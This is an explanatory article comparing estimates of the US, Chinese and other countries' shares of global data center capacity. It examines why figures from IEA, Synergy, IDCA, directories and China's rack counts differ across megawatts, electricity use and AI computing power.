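# Shares of global data center capacity held by the United States, China and other countries

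## What a country's share of data center capacity can mean

A country's share of global data center capacity can mean the part inside its borders or the part its companies own or use. The United States has the largest share, but estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from 43% to 72% and use different measures. The International Data Center Authority (IDCA), an industry body, put the US at 43% of capacity, according to Computer Weekly's *IDCA datacentres report*. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *Energy and AI* (2025), put it at 45% of data center electricity use. The market analysts at Synergy Research Group, in *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* (2025), put it at 55% of capacity at the sites of the largest cloud and internet companies. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, put it at 72% of AI computing power.

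Most of this spread exists because the organisations counted different things. A country's share of megawatts of equipment can be quite different from its share of electricity used over a year or of computing power, even when every figure is correct.

### Data centers and the companies that run them

A data center is a facility that houses computer systems and the equipment that keeps them running. It mainly contains servers, which are computers that process and store data. Servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data center, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Separate storage systems use about 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines use up to 5%. Cooling uses anywhere from about 7% in a large cloud company's efficient data center to over 30% in a less efficient corporate one. Batteries and backup generators are there for power failures and rarely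 run.

Analysts usually sort data centers by who operates them. Hyperscale operators are the roughly twenty largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba. Colocation is data center space that one company runs and rents to others. An on-premise data center, which some sources call an enterprise data center, is one that an organisation runs on its own site for its own use. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* reports that at the end of 2025 hyperscale operators had 48% of world capacity, other colocation 20% and on-premise sites 32%. The on-premise share was 56% in 2018. A national share that covers only hyperscale sites therefore leaves out about half of the world's capacity.

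The categories also overlap. Hyperscale operators lease a little over 40% of their capacity from other companies, which comes to about a fifth of the world total. Synergy counts this leased space as hyperscale. Counting it as colocation instead would make the colocation sector about twice as big, and adding landlords' figures to tenants' figures would count it twice. European law has no hyperscale category. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers enterprise and colocation data centers, as well as "co-hosting" data centers, where the operator supplies the computers as well as the building.

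### Megawatts and computing power

Data center companies tend to state a site's size in megawatts (MW) of electrical power. IT load, or critical IT load, is the power that a site can supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overheads. Facility power is the power the whole site can draw, including cooling and losses. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. The IEA's range for cooling is 7% to 30% of a site's electricity. At 30%, at most 70% reaches the computers, so the PUE is at least 1/0.7, or about 1.43. At 7%, the minimum is about 1.08.

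The word "capacity" is ambiguous. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, distinguishes the IT load that a site can serve from the grid connection its owner has requested. The grid connection is larger because it also has to cover cooling and a safety margin. The European Commission also distinguishes the load that a building's power and cooling systems can handle from the combined nominal demand of the machines installed so far. If half the racks in a hall built for 100 MW are empty, the installed machines might have a nominal demand of only 50 MW.

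Utilisation is the average power drawn as a fraction of installed capacity. It is well below 100%, partly because operators keep spare equipment for failures and maintenance. Smith and colleagues put the average draw at around 50% of grid-connection capacity, though they add that the documentation is poor. (They use "utilization" to mean something else, a server's computing work as a percentage of its maximum.) Utilisation also depends on the type of work. Training an AI model keeps servers busy for long stretches, while inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests, rises and falls with hourly demand.

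Researchers often measure AI capacity in computing power instead of watts. An AI chip is a processor specialised for the arithmetic that AI models need; Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the rated performance of a single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The seventh-generation TPU performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

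These are rated specifications, so an idle chip adds as much to a country's share of H100e as one that runs around the clock. The unit also leaves out the ordinary servers that handle email, payrolls and web pages, which still account for most of the sector. Dedicated AI data centers will use only a third of US data center electricity in 2026, according to a forecast by the research firm Gartner, reported in the Tom's Hardware article *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware*. Epoch AI provides a rough way to convert H100e back to megawatts. A site typically draws about twice the combined rated power of its AI chips, because the rest of the server, the network and the building also need power.

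### Converting one measure into another

IT load and electricity use are related by a simple formula:

annual electricity (TWh) = IT load (GW) × PUE × utilisation × 8.76

A year has 8,760 hours, so data centers that draw one gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) continuously use 8,760 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), a year.

A site with 100 MW of IT load and a PUE of 1.3 has a facility power of 130 MW. At 60% utilisation, it draws 78 MW on average and uses about 683 GWh a year. With the same 100 MW of IT load, it would use about 456 GWh a year at 40% utilisation and about 911 GWh at 80%.

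The formula can also be used in reverse to check published figures. Gartner (2026) gives world data center power demand in 2025 as 104 GW and electricity consumption as 447 TWh. Dividing 447 by 8.76 gives an average draw of 51 GW, or 49% of 104 GW. If the 104 GW is facility power, the world's data centers ran at 49% utilisation. If it is IT load, the 49% is PUE multiplied by utilisation, and with a PUE of 1.3 utilisation would be about 38%. The calculation is useless unless the reader knows whether the gigawatts measure facility power or IT load. Smith (2025), in slides on the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, also warns that a site's nameplate megawatts may not match its peak load, or any value from which an analyst could work out its consumption.

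A hypothetical example shows how much this can affect a country's share. Suppose the world has only two countries, both with the same PUE. Country A has 60 MW of IT load at 80% utilisation, and country B has 40 MW at 40%. A's chips are newer and do three times as much computing per watt as B's.

| Invented numbers | Country A | Country B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT load | 60 MW | 40 MW | 60% |
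| Average power drawn by the equipment | 48 MW | 16 MW | 75% |
| Rated computing power (B's output per MW = 1) | 180 | 40 | about 82% |

All three shares are correct and describe the same machines on the same day. A fourth share could be based on the computing the chips actually perform, which H100-equivalents do not measure. If that computing rises in proportion to the power the chips draw, A does 144 units of work and B does 16, which gives A a share of 90%.

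A country's share of electricity equals its share of IT load multiplied by the ratio of its PUE × utilisation to the world average of that product (weighted by IT load). For country A the PUEs cancel, so the ratio is 0.80/0.64, or 1.25, which turns 60% of IT load into 75% of electricity. The share of computing power is calculated the same way, with output per watt in place of PUE × utilisation. The shares therefore agree only when a country's data centers are about as busy, as efficient and as modern as the world average. A country that is building quickly and buying the newest chips tends to have a larger share of computing power than of megawatts.

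### Which sites, whose machines, which borders

Figures in the same unit can still differ in which data centers they count. Some cover only operating sites, while others include those planned or under construction. Synergy Research Group's *Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon* (2026) lists almost 1,500 future large sites worldwide, almost half of them in the US, where they would add around 45 GW of IT load. The IEA estimated in 2025 that strained electricity grids put around 20% of planned projects at risk of delay, and according to S&P Global's *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure*, some current plans may never materialise. Chip counts have a similar ambiguity, because customers may receive chips some time before anyone switches them on.

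A country's share also depends on whether capacity is assigned by location, to the country where the machines stand; by ownership, to the country of the company that owns them; or by use, to the country of whoever runs work on them. Each method gives a different country for one deal reported in March 2026. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was arranging to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, which a Southeast Asian company called Aolani Cloud was to buy, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). Those chips would count toward Malaysia's share by location, that of Aolani's home country by ownership, and China's by use.

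For the US, the gap between location and ownership runs the other way, because American companies operate so much capacity abroad. About 55% of hyperscale capacity is located in the US, but by Synergy's count Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone operate 58%, some of it in leased space, and each has data centers in many other countries. Meta, Oracle and Apple add to the American share. Use is harder to trace than location or ownership. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. Such renting affects national totals only when it crosses a border.

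A region's share also depends on which countries it includes. "Europe" may mean the 27 members of the European Union or a wider group that includes the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. In the IDCA figures that Computer Weekly reported, the UK has 2 GW of a world total of 67.7 GW, so leaving it out lowers Europe's share by about three percentage points. Industry reports often use EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). The *Data Centres Global Forecast Report* from the property consultancy Knight Frank divides the world into EMEA, Asia-Pacific and North America, so neither the US nor China has a separate figure in this breakdown. A share for EMEA includes data centers in the Gulf states and South Africa, which must be subtracted before comparing it with a share for the EU.

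Hong Kong raises a similar problem for China. IDCA lists it separately, and so do the UN's trade statistics, which count a chip shipped from Hong Kong to the mainland as an export, as the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025). This can distort estimates built on trade records. An analyst who ignores the onward shipment will attribute the chip to Hong Kong, and one who adds the shipment into Hong Kong to the shipment on to the mainland will count it twice.

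### What people use the share for

People most often quote these figures as a proxy for a country's capacity to train and run AI. Megawatts are a rough proxy because much of the world's data center equipment does work other than AI. H100-equivalents are a closer one, although a country's companies may run their models abroad.

That possibility is central to the debate over export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Analysts at IFP, the Institute for Progress, argue that restricting these sales is the best short-term way to maximize the American advantage in AI computing power. But when Tom's Hardware published *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs*, the rules allowed Chinese firms to rent chips in foreign-owned data centers abroad. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* points out that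 if firms can keep renting chips this way, controls on direct shipments may slow them less than policymakers intend. A low Chinese share by location would then understate what Chinese companies can do.

Governments worried about dependence on foreign infrastructure care about both where data centers are and who owns them. A state can usually claim jurisdiction over a data center on its own soil, but the operator's home state may also have a claim. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines this conflict for 775 data centers outside the US. Energy planners need to know how much electricity data centers draw and where. Even a national figure can be too coarse for them because nearly half of US data center capacity is in five regional clusters, according to the IEA.

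## Industry counts of facilities and megawatts

Facility counts are the simplest way to compare countries, but they are the weakest evidence on national shares. A room with a few dozen servers counts the same as a campus that draws a gigawatt, and the lists have large gaps. Voronoi's *Charted* (2026), a post on a data graphics site, puts the world total for June 2026 at roughly 11,600 facilities, with 4,423 (38%) in the United States and 369 (3%) in China.

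### Where the building counts come from

Voronoi's numbers probably go back to Data Center Map, a commercial directory run from Denmark. In March 2026 Data Center Map's *Data Centers* page listed 11,102 sites, 4,088 of them American and, again, exactly 369 Chinese. By August the directory had over 12,250 sites and over 4,500 in the US, according to 1440's *Explore a map of data centers worldwide*, so the June figures fall where they should. (One detail fits less well: Voronoi mentions 109 countries and the directory covers 174.)

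Operators submit most of the listings themselves, and the site helps customers get price quotes. A company with space to rent therefore has good reason to appear on it, but a bank with its own server hall or a Chinese operator that sells only in China has little reason to.

The American total also includes data centers that have not been built yet. *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of the directory's data as of February 2026, gives regional figures that add up to 3,068 operating sites and 1,556 that were under construction, planned or "land banked". The June numbers in *China's AI Data Center Boom* (2026) are similar, at more than 3,000 operating and more than 1,400 in development. In both sources, the count comes near 4,423 only when operating sites and those in development are added together.

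Other directories give different totals. *Countries that have the most data centres* (Bett, 2026) reports Statista figures for May 2026 of 5,427 data centers in the US and 449 in China. RiEnergia gives the same US count for November 2025 and puts it at close to 45% of the world's data centers. The match with the IEA's 45% figure for electricity use is a coincidence.

This higher count seems to come from the Cloudscene directory. Data Centre Solutions' *The United States counts 5,388 data centres* cites Cloudscene for a slightly earlier total and for the same 449 in China. In January 2021, Cloudscene listed about 2,600 American sites, or 33% of the world total, according to the US International Trade Commission's briefing *Data Centers Around the World*. China's share was 5.2%, which works out to a little over 400 sites. The American list therefore doubled in under five years while the Chinese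 list barely grew, even though China was building quickly. Better coverage of the US probably explains much of the American growth.

Definitions can change which region comes first. ABI Research's *How Many Data Centers Are There and Where Are They Being Built?* (2024) counted only colocation and hyperscale sites, expected 5,709 of them by the end of 2024, and ranked Asia-Pacific ahead of Europe and North America. Its total included 523 hyperscale sites, fewer than half of the 1,136 that Synergy Research Group counted at the same date. Mitchell's *Measuring Data Center Growth* reported that PeeringDB, a user-maintained registry, listed only 1,380 American data centers in July 2026, and that Brazil had the second most.

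Counting facilities without regard to their size understates Ireland's share of capacity. Ireland ranks 28th in the list that RiEnergia used, with 55 data centers, but 18 of those are hyperscale sites. Dublin alone is one of the eight largest markets in the world by hyperscale megawatts.

### How Synergy estimates megawatts

Synergy Research Group, which the analysis firm TechInsights now owns, publishes the most widely quoted shares of data center capacity in megawatts. For hyperscale capacity, its analysts review the data centers of 21 cloud and internet companies site by site. For colocation, they collect quarterly data on more than 320 companies. They estimate on-premise capacity from sales of data center hardware.

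The hyperscale part is probably the most reliable, since it covers a small number of companies with large, conspicuous sites. According to TechInsights' *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136*, Synergy also leaves out small network outposts that some companies call data centers and discounts marketing claims about capacity that may come later. The on-premise part is more indirect, because estimating installed megawatts from hardware sales requires assumptions about how long companies keep their servers and how much power each one needs. Synergy does not give those assumptions in its public releases.

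Nor can outsiders check the rest. TechInsights' *Hyperscale Market Tracker* offers paying clients the number of sites, their megawatts, the average IT load per site and the split between leased and owned space. The public gets a few percentages in each press release. These are the ones that concern the US share of hyperscale capacity:

| Date | US share | Rest of the world | Firms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
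| Third quarter of 2021 | 49% | China 15%, other Asia-Pacific 13%, EMEA 19%, Canada and Latin America 4% | 19 |
| Third quarter of 2022 | 52% (published in 2025) | not given | 21 |
| End of 2024 | 54% | Europe and China about a third of the balance each, or roughly 15% | 19 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 55% | not given | 21 |

The 2021 and 2024 releases specify critical IT load as the measure of capacity. China's share was about 15% in both. Europe's share is harder to compare because the 2021 figure of 19% also covers the Middle East and Africa.

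The 2021 figure of 49% may not belong to the same series as the later figures in the table, which rise to 55%. The Tech Capital reported at the time that the US share was falling by about a percentage point a year. If that had continued, the share would have been 48% in the third quarter of 2022, but Synergy now gives 52% for that quarter. It seems more likely that Synergy has since revised its older data than that the US share rose three points in a single year, as much as it rose over the next three years combined.

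The set of companies also changed. Synergy covered 19 firms in 2021 and at the end of 2024, and 21 by late 2025. In 2021 it listed IBM with Amazon, Microsoft and Google as having the broadest footprints, but later releases leave IBM out of that group. CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, had entered the top ten by August 2026. Adding companies to the count can raise the US share without any new construction. For example, the share would rise from 54% to 55% if the two added firms had all their sites in the US and increased the total by only 2.2%.

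The rise from 52% to 55% is more reliable because both figures come from one release by Synergy Research Group, which presumably calculated them for the same 21 firms.

### The largest markets

Synergy's July and August 2026 releases do not update the 55%, but the August one ranks individual markets, meaning US states and metropolitan areas around the world. The top twenty markets hold 60% of hyperscale capacity, and 15 of them are American, according to Synergy Research Group's *US Rises Again as Synergy Updates Its Ranking* (2026). Northern Virginia has 11% and Greater Beijing has 6%, according to *20 Markets Hold 60% Of Hyperscale Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). Oregon, Iowa, Ohio and the Dallas area come next, followed by Dublin and Shanghai. Dublin is the only European market in the top twenty. The data are from the first quarter of 2026 (TechInsights, *US Hyperscalers Now Drive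 15 of the World's Top 20 Datacenter Markets*).

The ranking allows a rough check on the national share. Apart from Northern Virginia and Beijing, the top twenty markets hold 43% of world capacity, or about 2.4% each. If the 14 American markets among these 18 are of average size, the 15 leading US markets hold about 44% of world capacity. The US would then need 11 of the 40 percentage points outside the top twenty to reach 55%. That looks likely, although the next twenty markets, which hold 19% of the total, include more foreign ones than the top twenty do.

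The trend also favours the US. Two years earlier, seven of the top twenty locations were outside the country, and now five are. Guangdong has joined the list, while Tokyo and Sydney have dropped out. Hyperscale capacity in Texas grew by 71% in a year, compared with 36% worldwide. Over roughly the same period, the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google fell from 59% to 57%, so other companies must account for some of the American gain.

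### From hyperscale sites to all data centers

Synergy Research Group said in July 2026 that the US would "continue to account for well over half" of operational data center capacity of all types over the next five years. The release gives no percentage.

Hyperscale operators hold 48% of world data center capacity. If the United States has 55% of that, its hyperscale sites make up 26.4% of the world total (0.48 × 0.55). To reach half, it would need another 23.6 percentage points, or about 45% of the colocation and on-premise space that makes up the other 52%. To reach 55% of the world total, it would need 55% of that space.

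The same arithmetic locates the disagreement with IDCA, which gives the US 43% of world capacity. If Synergy is right about hyperscale sites, IDCA's figure implies that the US has only about 32% of the rest. Most of the gap between "43%" and "well over half" may therefore concern company server rooms and smaller colocation sites, where the evidence is thinnest. (IDCA may of course also disagree about hyperscale sites.)

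Synergy's claim should become easier to meet as hyperscale data centers make up more of world capacity. Their share was 44% in early 2025, according to TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators*, and Synergy forecasts 67% by 2031. If the US still held 55% of hyperscale capacity then, it would need only 40% of the rest to hold half of the world total.

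### China's official count of racks

China publishes its own inventory, which counts racks, the cabinets that hold servers. The country had 10.85 million "standard racks" in use in June 2025, according to a vice-minister of industry quoted in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), on the news site Huanqiu. It had more than 13.73 million at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), from a Chinese trade promotion body. By June 2026 it had 15.56 million, according to 证券时报's *《2026综合算力全景分析》发布，算力产业正由规模扩张迈向体系化发展阶段*, a report in the financial daily Securities Times on an analysis released at the national computing conference. The count grew by 43% between June 2025 and June 2026.

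A standard rack is a unit of power as much as a piece of furniture. 中国信息通信研究院's *数据中心白皮书（2022 年）* (2022), a white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, counts each one at 2.5 kilowatts (kW). On that basis a 10 kW cabinet should count as four. If the convention still holds, the conversion is:

15.56 million racks × 2.5 kW = 38.9 GW

The same calculation gives about 27 GW for June 2025 and 34 GW for the end of that year. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026), a page from a market research firm, gives similar figures of 32 GW for the end of 2025 and roughly 40 GW in 2026. Those figures may come from the same calculation, so the agreement is weak confirmation.

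The 38.9 GW for China's racks is best read as nominal IT load, and it is very large compared with the industry inventories. It would be 57% of the 67.7 GW that IDCA counts worldwide. IDCA puts the US share at 43%, which would leave nothing for any other country, so the two inventories must measure different things.

The rack count also shows that the directory, with its 369 Chinese data centers, clearly misses most of what China has. If 369 sites held all 15.56 million racks, they would average about 42,000 racks, or 105 MW, each. Yet the entire Qingyang cluster, one of the hubs in China's national computing plan, has just over 110,000 racks in several data centers, according to 央视新闻's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV.

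Rack counts do not show how many racks are in use. Chinese officials track this with an occupancy rate, which 北京市人民政府's *名词解释*, a glossary from the Beijing city government, defines as racks actually used divided by all racks. A national action plan from 2024, 中国政府网's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, set a target of at least 60% by the end of 2025. It also generally barred cities with rates below 50% from planning new clusters or large data centers. Officials probably would not have set the 60% target if most racks had already been in use.

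At 60% occupancy, 38.9 GW of racks would hold equipment with a nominal load of about 23 GW. This reduction is correct only if "in use" describes all racks in working data centers, filled or not. If it means filled racks, the 38.9 GW needs no reduction, and the published totals do not show which meaning applies. Occupancy also differs by province, and the September report lists Shanxi, Qinghai and Xinjiang as having high rates.

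A rack full of servers can still sit idle. An official at the national supercomputing center in Taiyuan told 环球网 that joining a national network let the center pass its unused computing power to others. The network's members raised their utilisation by an average of 40% in 2024, according to the network. In September 2026 the industry ministry still promised to raise the use of existing computing resources in a five-year plan, according to 证券时报's *工信部：加快全国一体化算力网建设 有序部署万卡、十万卡及以上智算集群*.

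By contrast, a senior vice-president of Moore Threads, a Chinese AI chip maker, said in July 2026 that computing power was in short supply, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026"超节点"密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he may well be right. A country can be short of AI chips and have empty racks at the same time, particularly if the racks are far from customers or were built for servers that need much less power than AI systems do.

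### Planned capacity and forecasts for 2030

All the figures that follow are forecasts or plans. *US Data Center Capacity Will 'Double' Despite 'Local' Concerns* (Haranas, 2026) reports that more than 700 of the almost 1,500 sites in Synergy's pipeline are in the US. The US sites have a planned capacity of 45 GW, or a little over 60 MW each on average. Seven hyperscale companies are responsible for much of the growth, and another 67 companies are building large sites.

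This does not give a future American share, because Synergy Research Group reports gigawatts only for the US. Its world total is a number of sites, which has the same weakness as any other count of buildings. Its growth forecasts suggest a fairly stable share, since it expects total US capacity to double in three years and worldwide hyperscale capacity to double in about the same time.

*In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026), published in November by the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, projects a higher number, 118 GW for the US by 2030. If that number refers to facility power, the IT load would be only 91 GW at a PUE of 1.3.

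Synergy expects US capacity to double in the next three years. If growth continued at that rate, capacity would increase by a factor of about 2.8 between mid-2026 and the end of 2030, so it would have to start at about 42 GW to reach 118 GW. That is close to the 45 GW the US would have now if Synergy's pipeline would double current capacity. If the US instead has about 29 GW, as IDCA's figures indicate, capacity would have to quadruple to reach 118 GW.

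A starting point of 42 to 45 GW would put the US only slightly ahead of the 38.9 GW of nominal power in China's racks. But DIGITIMES expects the US to keep a substantial lead in installed capacity through 2030, so it presumably does not count every Chinese rack at the full 2.5 kW.

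## Estimates from electricity use

Estimates based on electricity use put the US share at roughly 40% to 46% in 2025. The best-known estimates are from the IEA, which most recently put the US at 46%, China at 24% and Europe at 15%. Very little of the underlying data comes from meter readings. According to the IEA, all historical global figures come from models, because very few governments require data centers to report their consumption and most companies do not publish it separately.

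### How the IEA builds its estimate

The IEA's method comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and starts from shipments of equipment. The market research firm IDC supplies the number of servers shipped each year, which the IEA compares with data from other analysts. The IEA then assumes a lifetime for each kind of server to estimate how many are still running. The model separates conventional servers from accelerated ones, which contain GPUs or similar chips, and divides sites into hyperscale, colocation and enterprise. The IEA estimates storage from disk shipments and network equipment from the number of ports on the servers.

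The next step is to estimate how much power a server draws:

average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × workload

Workload is the fraction of a server's computing resources in use. A modern server draws around 35% of its rated power when idle. A server rated at 1,000 watts would therefore draw 480 watts at a workload of 20% and 675 watts at 50%. The IEA puts average workloads below 20% in small corporate data centers and at up to 50% in hyperscale ones.

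To get national figures, the IEA divides the world's installed equipment among regions. It relies mainly on IDC's regional breakdown and refines it with market revenues and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. It then multiplies the electricity used by each region's equipment by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) ratio that depends on the climate and the type of site. The world average PUE in 2024 was 1.14 for hyperscale sites, 1.53 for colocation and 1.92 for enterprise.

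The IEA uses American estimates of server lifetimes, power and workloads for the whole world, so its utilisation figures for 2024 are almost the same everywhere, at 50% in the US and 48% in both China and Europe. The national shares therefore depend mostly on how many servers IDC assigns to each country. If Chinese servers are less busy than American ones, the IEA's model overstates China's electricity consumption.

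The estimate covers cooling and other overheads as well as computing equipment. It leaves out telephone and internet networks outside data centers, and cryptocurrency mining, which used about 125 TWh in 2023, more than a third as much as all data centers. "China" includes Hong Kong, and "Europe" includes the UK, Norway, Switzerland, Türkiye and Israel.

### The IEA's figures for 2020 to 2030

The IEA updated its estimates in April 2026. The table's figures for 2020 and 2024 come from *Energy and AI*, and those for 2025 and 2030 come from *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026). The 2030 column shows the Base Case, the IEA's central projection.

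| TWh (share of world) | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 108 (40%) | 183 (44%) | 224 (46%) | 426 (45%) |
| China | 62 (23%) | 102 (25%) | 117 (24%) | 277 (29%) |
| Europe | 57 (21%) | 68 (16%) | 72 (15%) | 114 (12%) |
| World | 269 | 416 | 485 | 945 |

The widely quoted 45% US share of global data center electricity use in 2024 is 44% rounded up. American data centers drew an average of about 21 GW that year (183 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours), Chinese ones 12 GW and European ones 8 GW.

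The US accounted for 47% of the electricity used by data center computing equipment worldwide in 2024. Its share falls to 44% when cooling and other overheads are included, because its data centers are cooled more efficiently. Their power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of total electricity use to the computing equipment's use, is 1.32, compared with 1.50 in China.

Data centers' electricity consumption rose by 17% worldwide in 2025. It rose by 22% in the US, 15% in China and 6% in Europe, and the US accounted for about 60% of the global increase. Since 2020 the US share of consumption has grown by six percentage points, and Europe's has fallen by almost as much.

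The US share barely changes in the projection for 2030. But Spencer and Singh kept the regional totals for 2030 almost the same as in the 2025 report, even though US consumption had grown quickly in the meantime. To match those totals, US growth would have to slow from 22% in 2025 to about 14% a year, while Chinese growth would have to rise from 15% to 19% a year.

Slow grid connections could hold back the US. There seems to be less reason to expect growth in China to accelerate, since the same report says that senior officials there have warned against overinvestment and that many projects have fallen through. The US share in 2030 seems at least as likely to be above 45% as below it. The IEA also models faster and slower growth, with world totals from 833 to 1,008 TWh in 2030, but gives no regional split for those cases.

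### Checks on the American figure

A 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which covers only the US, estimated that American data centers used 176 TWh in 2023, 14% more than the IEA's figure of 154 TWh. Using the laboratory's estimate would raise the US share for that year from 43% to 46%.

The two estimates are not independent, though. The IEA used the laboratory's method and many of its assumptions, and both rely on IDC's data. The laboratory's 2026 update, by Smith and colleagues, uses data from IDC, S&P Global and Omdia, which also supplies data to the IEA. If IDC has miscounted American servers, both estimates probably contain the error.

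Total electricity demand offers a rougher check. According to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*, US demand grew by 2% in 2025, and data centers contributed around half of the increase. With national consumption of roughly 4,300 TWh, the data center contribution is about 43 TWh, close to the 41 TWh in the table. Both figures rely on IEA publications, so the match shows that those publications are consistent but does not independently confirm them.

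Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta together used 110 TWh of electricity in 2024, about two-thirds of what the IEA estimates for all hyperscale sites. This figure is based on the companies' own reports, though Spencer and Singh had to infer Amazon's electricity use from its water use. The companies' totals are worldwide, so they help to test the global estimate but not the national shares.

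### What IDCA's gigawatts measure

IDCA's 43% also belongs with the electricity estimates, although Computer Weekly reported it as a share of capacity. Storrow (2026), in *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*, gives IDCA's figures in terawatt-hours, as 256 for the US and 74.4 for China. These match the published gigawatts if every gigawatt runs all year without a break:

US: 29.2 GW × 8.76 = 256 TWh

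China: 8.5 GW × 8.76 = 74 TWh

Data centers do not run at full capacity all year, so IDCA's gigawatts are almost certainly average power drawn, which makes some comparisons with industry inventories invalid. IDCA's 43% is a share of electricity and Synergy's figures are shares of IT load, so the gap between them does not show the US share of the world's colocation and on-premise capacity. US capacity is also higher than 29 GW. At 50% utilisation, an average draw of 29.2 GW requires about 58 GW of installed facility power, which is not far from the IEA's 52 GW for 2025. The 118 GW that DIGITIMES projects for 2030 would then double US capacity rather than quadruple it.

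IDCA and the IEA come close on the American share but disagree about nearly everything behind it. Assuming that IDCA's figures are for 2025, they compare as follows:

| TWh (share of world) | IEA | IDCA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 224 (46%) | 256 (43%) |
| China | 117 (24%) | 74 (13%) |
| All other countries | 144 (30%) | 263 (44%) |
| World | 485 | 593 |

IDCA's figure for China is lower than the IEA's 2023 estimate of 84 TWh. Its figure for the rest of the world is more than 80% higher than the IEA's, partly because of its numbers for Europe. IDCA's 5.5 GW for Germany would mean 48 TWh a year, two-thirds of the IEA's estimate for all of Europe. Adding its 2 GW for the UK brings the total to 66 TWh, which would leave only 6 TWh of the IEA's European total for Ireland, the Netherlands, France and all other European countries.

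The same Computer Weekly article also gives conflicting figures for data centers' share of Germany's electricity, 9.5% and 6.1%. The German figure of 5.5 GW fits the 9.5% share, but 6.1% would imply about 3.5 GW, or 31 TWh, which is easier to reconcile with the IEA's figure. The article also gives conflicting shares for the UK, 5.8% and 3.6%.

For Ireland, by contrast, IDCA's figure seems too low. IDCA estimates that data centers use 8.2% of the country's electricity. Ireland is one of the few places with official meter data, and its Central Statistics Office found that data centers used 21% of metered electricity consumption in 2023. Given discrepancies this large, IDCA's 43% figure only weakly supports the IEA's estimate.

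*Data centers use more power in the US* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the Energy Institute, an industry body that publishes an annual review of world energy statistics, put the US at nearly 40% of data center power demand in 2025. Gartner's estimate of the world total for that year, 447 TWh, is lower than the IEA's. Dividing the IEA's US figure by Gartner's world total gives an American share of 50%, while dividing it by IDCA's world total gives 38%.

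### How much electricity China's data centers use

China is the largest source of uncertainty in the national shares. The IEA acknowledges substantial gaps in the Chinese data, and its method is poorly suited to filling them because it uses a digital adoption index from 2016, only a year after China's data center sector began to expand quickly.

Some Chinese figures are much higher than the IEA's. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025) lists among its sources a 2021 Chinese government article that cites State Grid, the country's main grid company. According to the article, data centers accounted for 2.7% of national electricity consumption, compared with the IEA's figure of 1.1% for 2024. A 2.7% share in 2024 would be about 250 TWh instead of 102 TWh.

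The next table shows how the 2024 shares would change if the electricity use of China's data centers differed from the IEA's estimate, keeping the IEA's figures for all other countries. The lowest value assumes that the IEA overestimates China's use by as much as the comparison with IDCA suggests.

| China's consumption in 2024 | China's share | US share |
|---|---|---|
| 65 TWh | 17% | 48% |
| 102 TWh (IEA) | 25% | 44% |
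| 140 TWh | 31% | 40% |
| 250 TWh | 44% | 32% |

In the last row, China overtakes the US. This is hard to reconcile with China's official rack count. With a PUE of 1.5, consumption of 250 TWh means the computing equipment draws 19 GW on average. All the racks in China had a nominal load of about 27 GW in mid-2025, so average draw across them, including any empty racks, would have had to be 70% of that load. State Grid may have used a wider definition of a data center, or counted cryptocurrency mining.

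By contrast, 140 TWh would require only 39% of the nominal load, which is quite possible. It would also mean that the IEA has missed a good deal of Chinese equipment, or that the equipment is used much more heavily than the agency assumes. The 24 GW of facility power that the IEA counts in China for 2024 would have to run at 67% utilisation, instead of 48%, to use that much electricity.

IDCA's figure of 74 TWh, by contrast, fits the 28 GW that the IEA counts in 2025 only if utilisation is about 30%. Chinese officials often complain about idle computing power, so utilisation this low cannot be ruled out either.

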